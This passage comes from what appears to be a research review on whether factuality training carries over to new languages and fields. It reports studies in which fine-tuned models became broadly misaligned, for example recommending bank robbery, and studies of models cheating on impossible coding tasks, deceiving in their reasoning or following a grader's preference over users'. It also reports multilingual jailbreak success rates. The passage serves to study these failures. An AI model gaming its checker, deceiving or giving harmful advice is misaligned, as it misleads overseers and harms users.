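The two averages, $\mu_{\text{other}}$ and $\mu_{\text{en}}$, come from the same 750 claims in the other language and in English. $R$ is the matrix that brings the claims' activations closest to those of their English translations. It can rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them, so no information is lost. RoSh applies this step at up to three layers, chosen separately for each language.

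The paper gives a toy example, reduced here to two dimensions. In English, two true claims have activations $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, and two false ones have $(-2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$. The model's verdict depends only on the first number. In Arabic, the true claims are at $(4, 7)$ and $(6, 7)$ and the false ones at $(4, 3)$ and $(6, 3)$, so only the second number separates true from false. Subtracting the Arabic average, $(5, 5)$, moves $(4, 7)$ to $(-1, 2)$, and a clockwise quarter turn then moves it to $(2, 1)$, the activation of a true English claim.

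The next table compares RoSh with several controls, averaged over eight models and seven languages. (The paper's main results are slightly higher, at 0.823 before and 0.859 after.)

| Change to the activations | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| RoSh | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| RoSh's map at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Map that may also stretch and discard | 0.786 |
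| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Scrambled pairs | 0.621 |

For the scrambled pairs, the team matched each claim with the English version of a random other claim before calculating $R$. This kept the activations and their averages the same and broke only the link between each claim and its translation. The result was far worse than doing nothing, so RoSh needs correct matching, and its gain does not come just from making the activations look more English in general. However, the control does not show that RoSh moves a truth signal in particular, because the rotation aligns everything that the activations encode about a claim.

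Most of the improvement came from the two smallest models, which had the largest gaps. The other six gained about 0.015 on average. The claims were also simple, and nearly three quarters concerned twin cities, shared borders or official languages. RoSh needs translated claims for every new language and some truth labels to choose the layers, so it is evidence that researchers can adapt a signal with little effort, but it does not show that an English signal works in other languages without this adaptation.

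### Training Hindi towards the English signal

*Truth in Contrast* derives its signal from the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. Let $q_1(y)$ be the probability of a claim $y$ after a prompt that introduces a factual statement, and $q_0(y)$ its probability after one that introduces a false statement. The factual evidence for the claim is

$$E(y) = \log q_1(y) - \log q_0(y)$$

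with both terms averaged over the length of the claim. Many things affect the probability of a sentence, such as rare words or an unusual language, but these tend to raise or lower both terms together and so largely cancel out. Averaged over 24 models, this score had an AUROC of 0.78 in English, 0.71 in German and 0.58 in Hindi.

Each claim can be plotted as a point with $\log q_0$ on one axis and $\log q_1$ on the other. Moving along one diagonal changes the difference between the two values, which is the factual evidence, while moving along the other changes how probable the claim is overall without changing the evidence.

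The team trained two small Qwen models so that a translated claim would have the same evidence as the English original. For $N$ pairs of claims, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[E_{\text{new}}(y_i^{\text{Hindi}}) - E_{\text{old}}(y_i^{\text{English}})\Big]^2$$

where "old" is the model before training. Suppose an English claim has $\log q_1 = -2.0$ and $\log q_0 = -2.4$, so its evidence is 0.4. Its Hindi translation has $-5.0$ and $-5.1$, so its evidence is only 0.1 and it adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the sum. Values of $-4.8$ and $-5.2$ would bring this down to 0. The Hindi sentence doesn't have to become as probable as the English one. Nor does the training need anyone to label Hindi claims as true or false.

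For comparison, the team also trained models to match both log-probabilities in full. The table shows the AUROC on claims held out of training.

| Model and language | Before | Evidence only | Both probabilities | English, before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-2B, German | 0.774 | 0.822 | 0.699 | 0.839 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B, Hindi | 0.514 | 0.571 | 0.506 | 0.839 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, German | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.759 | 0.879 |
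| Qwen-3.5-4B, Hindi | 0.570 | 0.705 | 0.571 | 0.879 |

Matching only the evidence helped in all four cases, while matching everything made German worse and hardly changed Hindi. The larger model closed 44% of its gap between Hindi and English. The smaller one was still not far above chance in Hindi, perhaps because it processes the language less well.

The larger model also wrote Hindi biographies of 50 people. Matching the evidence raised the share of correct claims from 27.5% to 32.9%, and the number of correct claims per biography from 3.2 to 3.6. Matching both probabilities raised the share almost as much, to 32.4%, but the number of correct claims fell to 2.7, so the share rose mostly because the model made fewer claims. With only 50 biographies, the gain from matching the evidence could be partly luck. Still, this is a rare case in which researchers strengthened a truth signal using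 short statements and then saw more accurate writing on a different task.

### Moving a steering direction between datasets

Steering tests a signal more directly than probing, because it changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. In *REFLEX*, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) used steering to improve fact-checking. They compared a model before and after fine-tuning and collected the claims on which only one version gave the right verdict. They used these claims to calculate two kinds of direction, one for what fine-tuning had improved and one for what it had damaged. Steering then pushed the model towards the improvements or away from the damage.

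The team calculated directions on one dataset and applied them to a model fine-tuned on another. RAW-FC contains claims checked by the website Snopes, and LIAR-RAW contains claims checked by PolitiFact. The table shows the change in macro-F1, in points, compared with no steering.

| Direction from | Applied to | Llama 2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-FC | LIAR-RAW | +7.54 | −1.61 |
| LIAR-RAW | RAW-FC | −13.39 | −17.31 |

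Only one of the four transfers helped, and both models performed much worse when the direction came from LIAR-RAW. Kong and colleagues argue that directions transfer well when they come from a model that performs well on its own dataset. This is plausible, but their reported correlation of 0.95 is based on only these four cases.

The directions may also encode something other than truth. On LIAR-RAW, one prompt led Llama 2 to label 842 of 855 test claims "half-true" before fine-tuning. A direction calculated from such verdicts could partly reflect a preference for certain labels, which would hurt performance on a dataset with a different mix of labels. Either way, these two datasets are far more alike than hospital notes and leases, because both contain English claims from American fact-checking websites and the team used the same three labels for both.

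### A readable signal may go unused

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. Orgad and colleagues had models answer each question 30 times and used a probe to choose the best answer. For some types of question, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points over the model's usual answer. The largest gains came on questions where the model did not favour the correct answer, for instance because it usually gave the same wrong one. The activations contained information about which answer was right, but the model tended to write something else. Ahmad's team found a smaller gap of this kind even in English, where probes scored 0.935 and the models' own verdicts scored 0.870.

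These gaps may mean that the model already has the knowledge and training only has to connect it to the output. They may also arise because the probe, which learns from labelled examples, combines activations in a way that the model never does. In that case, training has no existing mechanism to strengthen.

Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured how much more probable the correct answer was than a wrong one, on a logarithmic scale. Steering along directions specific to one kind of statement increased this margin by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the general direction also reflected the model's tendency to agree with users, which may have distorted the result. If the result holds up, the signal that is easiest to read in every field is not the one that affects what the model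 writes.

Training on hospital notes could reduce errors by strengthening a truth signal specific to medicine. It could also work without any truth signal, by making the model write less or check the source more often.

A direct test would have a model trained on hospital notes summarise leases. If blocking a truth direction undid more of the improvement than blocking a random direction, the model would probably be using that signal in the new field. None of these studies ran such a test on a model with factuality training. Researchers would also need to fit new probes after training, because training can move the signals. Probes for ordinary truth detected answers changed to please the user with an AUROC of 0.74 in Llama-70B before it was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version.

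## Other behaviours trained in a narrow field

Training in a single field can change how a model behaves in many others. The best-known cases involve bad behaviour. For example, a model trained to give wrong advice about cars may also recommend robbing a bank. Good behaviour seems to spread too, but fewer experiments have tested this, and they offer little direct evidence about faithful summaries.

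### From wrong advice to crime

Emergent misalignment is the spread of harmful behaviour from narrow training data to unrelated requests. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each type of answer and tested them on 44 unrelated questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

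Wrong advice caused a similar amount of misalignment in all eight fields, while correct advice caused none. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. For health, a training set with 25% subtly wrong answers was enough to cause mild misalignment.

To find out why, the team broke GPT-4o's activations down into millions of features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", is most active in text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They propose that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on wrong medical advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with the rest of their behaviour.

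In this study, strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors. Strengthening other features, such as one for sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors. Malice and inaccuracy therefore seem to be at least partly separate in GPT-4o, so a method that reduces one may not reduce the other.

### The task matters more than the field

Later studies found less uniform effects. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models, each trained on risky financial advice, reckless sports advice or bad medical advice, with ordinary chat making up half the data. Only one, a Qwen3-8B model trained on financial advice, became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models and finds large differences that do not follow model size. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, though the training method may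 simply have had little effect on it.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad answers from each combination of three fields (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation) to separate the effects of field and task. Misbehaviour spread easily to new fields when the task stayed the same, but less easily to new tasks.

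In a related experiment, a student model learned to match the word probabilities of a misaligned teacher. As an example, the table gives the share of the student's answers that were coherent but misaligned.

| Teacher trained on bad | Medical tutoring | Financial tutoring | Medical advice | Sports summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 45.2% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| Sports summaries | 8.5% | 10.5% | 22.2% | 24.5% |

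Training a model to tutor badly in medicine also made it tutor badly in finance. It had an even larger effect on the model's medical advice, probably because advice and tutoring both tell the user what to do. The effect on summaries was smaller, which may be partly because a request for a summary leaves less room for a harmful answer.

Askin and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences, where they could control how similar the fields and tasks were. After they taught it the unwanted answer for one task in one field, that answer became 84 to 93 percentage points more common for the same task in all five fields, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training field. For the other tasks, the increase ranged from about 0 to 78 points.

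The bad summaries in this study were unfaithful because they removed qualifications and played down risks. If good summarising spreads in the same way, a model trained on hospital notes should improve more at summarising leases than at answering questions about them. The biography experiments by Yuan's team suggest a similar pattern, since their models improved slightly on other long answers and got worse at short ones.

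### A little good data reverses the effect

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on good examples. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment rate was 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. Askin and colleagues likewise found that good data from almost any combination of field and task brought misalignment close to zero.

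But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another field had removed the general misbehaviour without fully correcting the original fault. Similarly, training on hospital notes might make a model more careful with leases but still prone to misreading a break clause.

Some fast reversals may also be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a model's misalignment almost at once, but that differences in answer length largely explained this. With the lengths evened out, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

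### Would good medical training spread as well?

One argument that factuality alignment would spread beyond clinical summarisation is that bad behaviour is hard to keep narrow. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved elsewhere. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites earlier tests of several methods for containing the misbehaviour, none of which fully succeeded. Apparently "give bad advice" is easier to learn than "give bad advice only about medicine". If so, "check the source" may be easier to learn than "check the source only in hospital notes".

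Results from reinforcement learning support this argument. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers, it became broadly misaligned in several fields, although it received only a score for each answer and no examples to copy. They suggest that the model was already capable of the general behaviour and that training only had to select it.

The main objection is that an already helpful model has less to learn from good examples. Suppose a model behaves like a careful writer 99% of the time and a careless one 1% of the time. The careful writer is wrong 1% of the time and the careless one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one wrong answer raises the probability of the careless writer from 1% to 34%, while one correct answer raises the probability of the careful writer only from 99% to 99.5%. Fine-tuning does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it also tends to change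 a model more when an example is unexpected.

This objection is weaker for hallucinations than for malice, because models still hallucinate often. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, averaged more than one error per summary before HDSR-PL training.

Another objection is that small factual corrections give a weaker signal than blatantly bad advice. The evidence is mixed. In the GPT-4o experiments, subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. However, models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which the team classed as incoherent and resampled, and this may have hidden some of their effect. Also, even a subtly wrong answer gives bad advice, whereas two summaries in a preference pair may differ only in whether an ultrasound had a result.

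### Rewarding good behaviour in health conversations

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this more directly in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with synthetic health conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness about uncertainty and willingness to accept correction. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing power.

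The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health and significantly worse on one. Across all 19, it scored an average of 11.3 percentage points higher. The table shows the four results that the team reports in most detail. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Usual training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0% | 98.3% |
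| Avoiding deception in its reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% |
| General misalignment (difference not significant) | 84.0% | 87.7% |

This is good evidence that behaviour learned in health conversations can affect very different tasks. A related experiment used conversations from twelve fields and showed that the improvements came from the reward. Seven of the ten selected tests improved significantly with the original reward, but none did when the team kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

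Refusals may explain part of the improvement. The model trained on all twelve fields refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. On requests that neither model refused, the twelve-field model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. The exception was the test for avoiding deception in reasoning, so the health-trained model's gain on that test may also come partly from refusals.

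None of the four results in the table measures false statements about the world. The closest evidence on factuality comes from the medical tests, where the twelve-field model improved most on measures such as factual accuracy and avoiding errors. Its training included health conversations, but a version trained without health or science conversations made similar overall gains on medical tests.

This training was also much broader than clinical factuality training. It covered fifteen traits and many kinds of situation, while *SYNFAC-EDIT*, for example, corrects one type of document. Its success therefore does not guarantee that clinical factuality training will generalise.

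In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the multi-field experiment with open models and their own data. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve, which fits the main objection above.

Bad training does not always spread, either. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their twelve-field model on bad medical advice. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by 0.31, compared with 0.35 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. But its score on questions about alignment fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other model. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, since the other model had none.

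### What English safety training leaves uncovered

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, seems to carry over only partly to other languages. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) translated 100 safety-related questions into five languages and gave them to three models. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer.

| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
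|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 22% | 50% | 15% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 9% | 14% | 4% | 24% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 9% | 21% | 20% | 69% | 98% |

Safety training for Llama and Gemma focused on English, while Qwen's covered both English and Chinese. All three models did much worse in Bengali and Swahili.

The team traced this to a difference in probabilities. For a safe answer $y_w$ and an unsafe answer $y_l$ to the same question $x$, the reward gap is

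$$G = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. A larger gap means that the model favours the safe answer more strongly. Llama's average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili.

Multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO) trains the model to match the English gap in other languages. For each pair, the loss is

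$$\big(\beta\, G_{\text{new}}^{\text{other}} - G_{\text{old}}^{\text{English}}\big)^2 + \big\lVert h_{\text{new}}^{\text{English}} - h_{\text{old}}^{\text{English}} \big\rVert^2$$

Here "old" refers to the model before training, $\beta$ is a scaling factor, and $h$ is the list of activations at the end of the English question. The second term discourages changes to how the model processes English. With $\beta = 1$ and Llama's average gaps, the first term starts at $(0.05 - 1.58)^2 \approx 2.34$. If the Swahili gap rises to 1.0, the term falls to about 0.34. The term would rise again if the gap went beyond 1.58, whereas DPO always rewards a larger gap.

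The team used 100 English preference pairs and their machine translations into six languages. The next table shows how often attacks on Llama succeeded in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages.

| Language | Before | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
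| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| Average | 31.9% | 14.7% | 6.0% |

MPO helped most where DPO had failed. In Swahili, DPO did almost nothing to reduce successful attacks, while MPO cut them by more than two thirds. Scores on general tests barely fell, and scores on multilingual mathematics improved. However, unrelated replies counted as successful attacks, so some of the failures in Swahili may reflect poor comprehension, and some of the gain may come from more relevant replies.

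All six languages appeared in the training data, so these results show that adaptation can require few resources, but not that English training alone protects Swahili users. The scores before training suggest that English training alone is often not enough.

The same method might also transfer faithfulness. *Truth in Contrast* took a similar approach when it trained Hindi claims to match the factual evidence of their English versions. Hospital summaries would be harder because two 100-token summaries may differ in only five tokens, while a refusal and a harmful answer usually differ in almost every word. If the total log-probability of those five tokens is 5 higher in the faithful summary, the gap averaged over all 100 tokens is only 0.05, the same as Llama's safety gap in Swahili.

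The English gap may also be negative, if a model assigns a higher probability to an error such as "the ultrasound showed no clot" than to the truth. MPO would then train the model to prefer the same error in Swahili. A team would have to improve faithfulness in English first, or leave out pairs that the English model ranks wrongly.

### Variety can also favour pleasing the checker

Narrow training can teach narrow habits. Training on hospital notes, leases and news reports together might prevent this, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, suggests that it has a risk. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing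 power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. These strategies include checking the source, but also working out what earns a reward.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each training step in which a habit helps multiplies the odds of that habit by $e^{0.01}$, and training lasts 1,000 steps.

| Habit | One field | Ten fields, 100 steps each |
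|---|---|---|
| Using favoured clinical phrases | × 22,000 | × 2.7 |
| Checking the source | × 22,000 | × 22,000 |
| Pleasing the checker | × 163,000 | × 163,000 |

The clinical phrases help only in hospital notes, so variety nearly eliminates their advantage, while the other two habits help everywhere. Pleasing the checker grows faster here because the example gives it a larger advantage per step (0.012 instead of 0.01). Such an advantage could arise from mistakes by the checker that benefit a model trying to get its approval. With a perfect checker, the two habits would earn the same reward.

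How likely a behaviour is at the start of training also matters, and reasoning about the checker may be rare at first. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests that this rarity offers limited protection, because in that model even a very rare tendency to seek reward comes to dominate if training is varied enough.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another. Versions from later in training followed the grader's preference more often. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect in the open model Olmo 3.

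In the health experiment, rewarding good behaviour in conversations made the model cheat less on coding tasks, which is mildly reassuring. The results were less reassuring in a different set of runs on impossible coding tasks, where the twelve-field model misbehaved about half the time, much like the comparison model.

Existing factuality results can't establish whether factuality alignment generalises if the same checker supplies both the training signal and the score. Mask-DPO, for instance, seemed to benefit from more varied topics, but it used the same checker to choose its training pairs and to measure that benefit.

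Using different checkers for different fields should help, since copying the source's wording might score well with one and not another. It would help less against a model that can work out which checker is scoring it. Researchers could look for this by adapting the o3 test to summaries, teaching one copy of a summariser that its checker ignores drug doses and another that its checker examines them closely. If the first copy then made more dosage errors, it would be tailoring its summaries to the checker.

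## Experiments that adapt or rebuild the method for a new field

There is better evidence for repeating the training method in a new field than for using a clinically trained model there. Teams have used similar methods to try to make models more factual on news, online posts, regulations and financial data, and most measured an improvement. But when one team trained a model on clinical preference pairs and tested it on general summaries, the summaries became less faithful.

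### SALT on clinical conversations and on news

Yao and colleagues made an early comparison using SALT, the method that trains differently on words that an editor kept, added or removed. They developed it for notes on conversations between doctors and patients. News articles do not come with edited drafts, so they used "imitation edits", treating each article's human-written summary as if someone had produced it by editing the model's own summary.

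Imitation edits changed far more of the text than real ones, about 46% of the words compared with the 6% or so that clinicians and scribes had changed in the model's notes. The team therefore ignored single-word mismatches and dropped examples in which most of the words differed. This reduced the share of changed words to 19% and removed about a fifth of the data.

The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for T5, a small model. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words a summary shares with the human-written one. CNN and XSum are collections of news articles, and the model tested on XSum was first trained to summarise CNN articles.

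| Test | Before | Ordinary training on new examples | SALT on the same examples | Extra gain from SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical conversations | 36.01 | 36.09 | 36.57 | 0.48 |
| CNN | 36.44 | 36.97 | 37.59 | 0.62 |
| XSum | 17.40 | 26.56 | 27.03 | 0.47 |

SALT raised word-overlap scores by about half a point in all three cases, so the method worked about as well on news as on clinical conversations. However, the gain is small, and word overlap is a weak measure of faithfulness. On medical terms, SALT only brought the clinical model back to its starting score.

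Adapting the model to XSum also lowered its score on CNN articles, from 36.2 to 26.0 with ordinary training and to 28.6 with SALT. Mixing some old CNN examples into the SALT training raised the CNN score to 37.7 but lowered the XSum score by about one point. A team that wants one model for both hospital notes and leases should probably keep some hospital notes in the training data.

### Choosing pairs with two imperfect metrics

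Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, needed only source documents:

1. The model writes two similar summaries of a document. One is the most probable summary that its search finds. The other is either the runner-up or the result of always choosing the likeliest next word.
2. Two metrics score both summaries. One metric measures similarity in meaning to the document, and the other measures entailment.
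3. The team keeps the pair only if both metrics prefer the same summary.
4. DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs.

If the two metrics each pick the more faithful summary 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on the right answer in 64% of pairs and on the wrong one in 4%. The filter then discards the other 32%, and about 94% of the remaining labels are correct. The real filter discarded between 27% and 37% of pairs, which is consistent with this example. It is also consistent with two weaker metrics that often make the same mistakes, in which case the labels would be less accurate.

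The table compares this method with two others. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), here based on people's overall preferences. The other is a fixed rule that always labels the summary from the more careful search as better, without scoring either summary. The scores come from AlignScore, a factuality metric that was not used in training. TL;DR is a collection of Reddit posts.

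| Dataset | Model | Before | RLHF | Fixed rule | Two metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BART | 61.9 | – | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| XSum | GPT-J | 59.7 | – | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| XSum | Llama 3.2 3B | 86.1 | – | 79.8 | 88.7 |
| XSum | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 82.5 | – | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| TL;DR | BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| TL;DR | GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| TL;DR | Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 86.4 | 93.5 |
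| TL;DR | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 89.1 | – | 89.7 | 90.9 |

The two-metric method improved every model on both datasets. The largest gains were on XSum, for BART and GPT-J. Both had undergone SFT on human-written summaries, some of which contain hallucinations. Llama and DeepSeek, which had not undergone this training, started with much higher scores and gained much less. Part of the improvement may come from undoing damage from that SFT.

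RLHF lowered the AlignScore of all three models it was tried on. A second factuality metric, FactCC, also fell for BART and Llama but not for GPT-J. The fixed rule lowered AlignScore in four of eight cases, but FactCC rose in all four, so it is unclear whether those summaries became less faithful.

Similar pairs worked better than dissimilar ones. For BART on XSum, the score reached 86.6 when the two summaries were close variants and 72.0 when the worse one came from random sampling. Each team has to tune how different the two outputs should be. As the noise level rose in *SCOPE* (2025), preference training went through the same three phases for summaries of chat messages and for text generated from data.

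The gains are less certain than the table suggests. AlignScore and one of the training metrics both rely on entailment, so they may miss the same errors. ChatGPT also preferred the original models' summaries for overall quality in seven of eight comparisons, apparently because the new summaries left out details. The method has no controls on coverage comparable to VERI-DPO's.

### Feedback on seven kinds of document

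Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, built a much more varied training set, FeedSum. It contains 2,000 documents each from news, how-to guides, government reports, medical research papers, everyday dialogues, interviews and meetings. Thirteen models summarised the documents, and a language model judged the summaries.

The team compared several kinds of feedback. The simplest was one overall score from 1 to 5. The most detailed kind checked each sentence against the document and each key fact against the summary. This gave three percentages: faithfulness (the share of sentences that the document supports), completeness (the share of key facts that the summary covers) and conciseness (the share of sentences that convey a key fact). The better summary in each pair had to average at least 80%, and the worse one had to score at least 20 points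 lower.

The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Unless it states otherwise, each row uses DPO on about 92,000 pairs.

| Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| One overall score from a small judge | 83.6% | 59.4% | 45.3% |
| Three coarse scores from a large judge | 88.9% | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Detailed feedback from a large judge | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |
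| Detailed feedback, 5,000 pairs | 91.3% | 60.6% | 58.7% |
| 5,000 clinical pairs from *SYNFAC-EDIT* | 78.9% | 52.0% | 56.3% |
| SFT on human-written summaries | 77.4% | 49.6% | 66.6% |

Detailed feedback cut the share of unsupported sentences from 13.6% to 6.9%, and the summaries covered slightly more key facts. When people checked summaries of 70 documents, faithfulness also rose, from 90.2% to 98.0%.

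Detailed feedback may work better partly because it makes the style of older models a weaker clue to which summary is better. With three coarse scores, models that predate large language models wrote 81% of the worse summaries and only 5% of the better ones. By the formula from Curci and colleagues, a model could pick the better summary about 88% of the time just by recognising the older models' style. With detailed feedback, the older models wrote 31% of the worse summaries and 19% of the better ones, so the same shortcut would work only about 56% of the time.

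These results support recipe transfer, but the training and test documents came from the same seven collections, and the main results are averages over all seven. They therefore do not show whether the gain was as large for medical papers as for news, or whether it would extend to other kinds of document.

### When clinical pairs made general summaries worse

The *SYNFAC-EDIT* row is the closest thing to a direct test of the question about clinical training. After DPO on clinical pairs, the share of unsupported sentences in general summaries rose from 13.6% to 21.1%. Taking the 5,000 FeedSum pairs as training on the target field gives

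$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{13.6 - 21.1}{13.6 - 8.7} = \frac{-7.5}{4.9} \approx -1.5$$

Song and colleagues suggest that the clinical set was too small and too narrow. Size alone can't explain the result, because 5,000 of their own pairs worked well. The narrow subject may have contributed, but the two sets also differ in how the pairs were made. Many *SYNFAC-EDIT* edits do not make the summary false, and many of its better summaries were written by physicians and may contain unsupported details. The other model in the table trained on human-written summaries also became much less faithful.

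The team did not test the clinically trained model on clinical notes, so the training may have failed there too. The comparison also does not show that clinical training never transfers. VERI-DPO, for example, selects its training pairs by how well the patient's record supports them, and the comparison included no model trained on such pairs.

### New lists of errors for law, finance and meetings

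Some teams have rebuilt the method around the mistakes that matter in their field. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, did this for technical regulations, such as safety standards for hydrogen storage. They defined five types of error:

- a wrong limit, such as 75 MPa (a unit of pressure) instead of 70;
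- a wrong unit, such as 70 bar instead of 70 MPa;
- a wrong scope, such as "all storage systems" instead of "stationary storage";
- a wrong level of obligation, such as "should" instead of "shall";
- a missing or altered condition, such as leaving out that a rule applies only above 50 MPa.

Their method, DetailDPO, takes a correct answer and changes exactly one such detail to create the worse output. For example, it makes a limit wrong by raising or lowering the number by 10% to 20%. The method resembles *SYNFAC-EDIT*, except that every edit makes the text wrong.

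The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 pairs, then tested it on company filings and clinical guidelines without further training. The table gives the share of details the model got wrong.

| Documents | Before | SFT | Ordinary DPO | DetailDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations | 28% | 19% | 15% | 11% |
| Company filings | 26% | 21% | 18% | 15% |
| Clinical guidelines | 24% | 20% | 17% | 14% |

The error rate fell by 17 points on regulations, 11 on filings and 10 on guidelines, a good result for both the recipe and model transfer. The transfer ratio for filings and guidelines is unknown because nobody trained a model on either, but it would be about 0.6 for both if the gain on regulations is used as a rough substitute for the gain from such training.

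The task was narrower than summarisation, however. The model filled in a structured form and was scored only on details that the experts had listed. Omitting a listed detail should count as an error, so the model should not score better by saying less. But the score would not count an extra requirement that the model invented, which is the same kind of error as a clinical summary reporting an ultrasound result that appears nowhere in the notes.

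In finance, dates are a frequent source of errors. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, give the example of a model that reported a company's earnings per share correctly but dated them 15 May instead of 31 March. Their checker therefore splits an answer into facts with four parts: company, measure, value and date. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

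$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(e^{-\eta \min(n,\,\gamma)} + b\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong facts, $\eta$ sets how fast the reward falls with each error, and $\gamma$ caps the number of errors that count. The term $b$ is 1 if the answer contains at least as many facts as the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original answer had 10 facts, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 4$. A new answer with 10 facts, two of them wrong, scores $(0.37 + 1)/2 \approx 0.68$, while an answer with 6 facts, all correct, scores $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. For any $\eta$ and $\gamma$, only answers that are long enough score above 0.5, and they always do. This prevents the model from saying less, but it also means that an answer padded with false facts scores higher than a shorter, correct one. That would be dangerous in a hospital, where the notes may contain little to report.

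With the reward, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score on the team's own test set rose from 90.2 to 93.3 out of 100, and the number of facts per answer rose from 10.8 to 12.3. Without the reward's length term, the score rose to 91.9 and the number of facts to 11.2. Of the remaining errors, 55% were missing dates and 28% were wrong dates.

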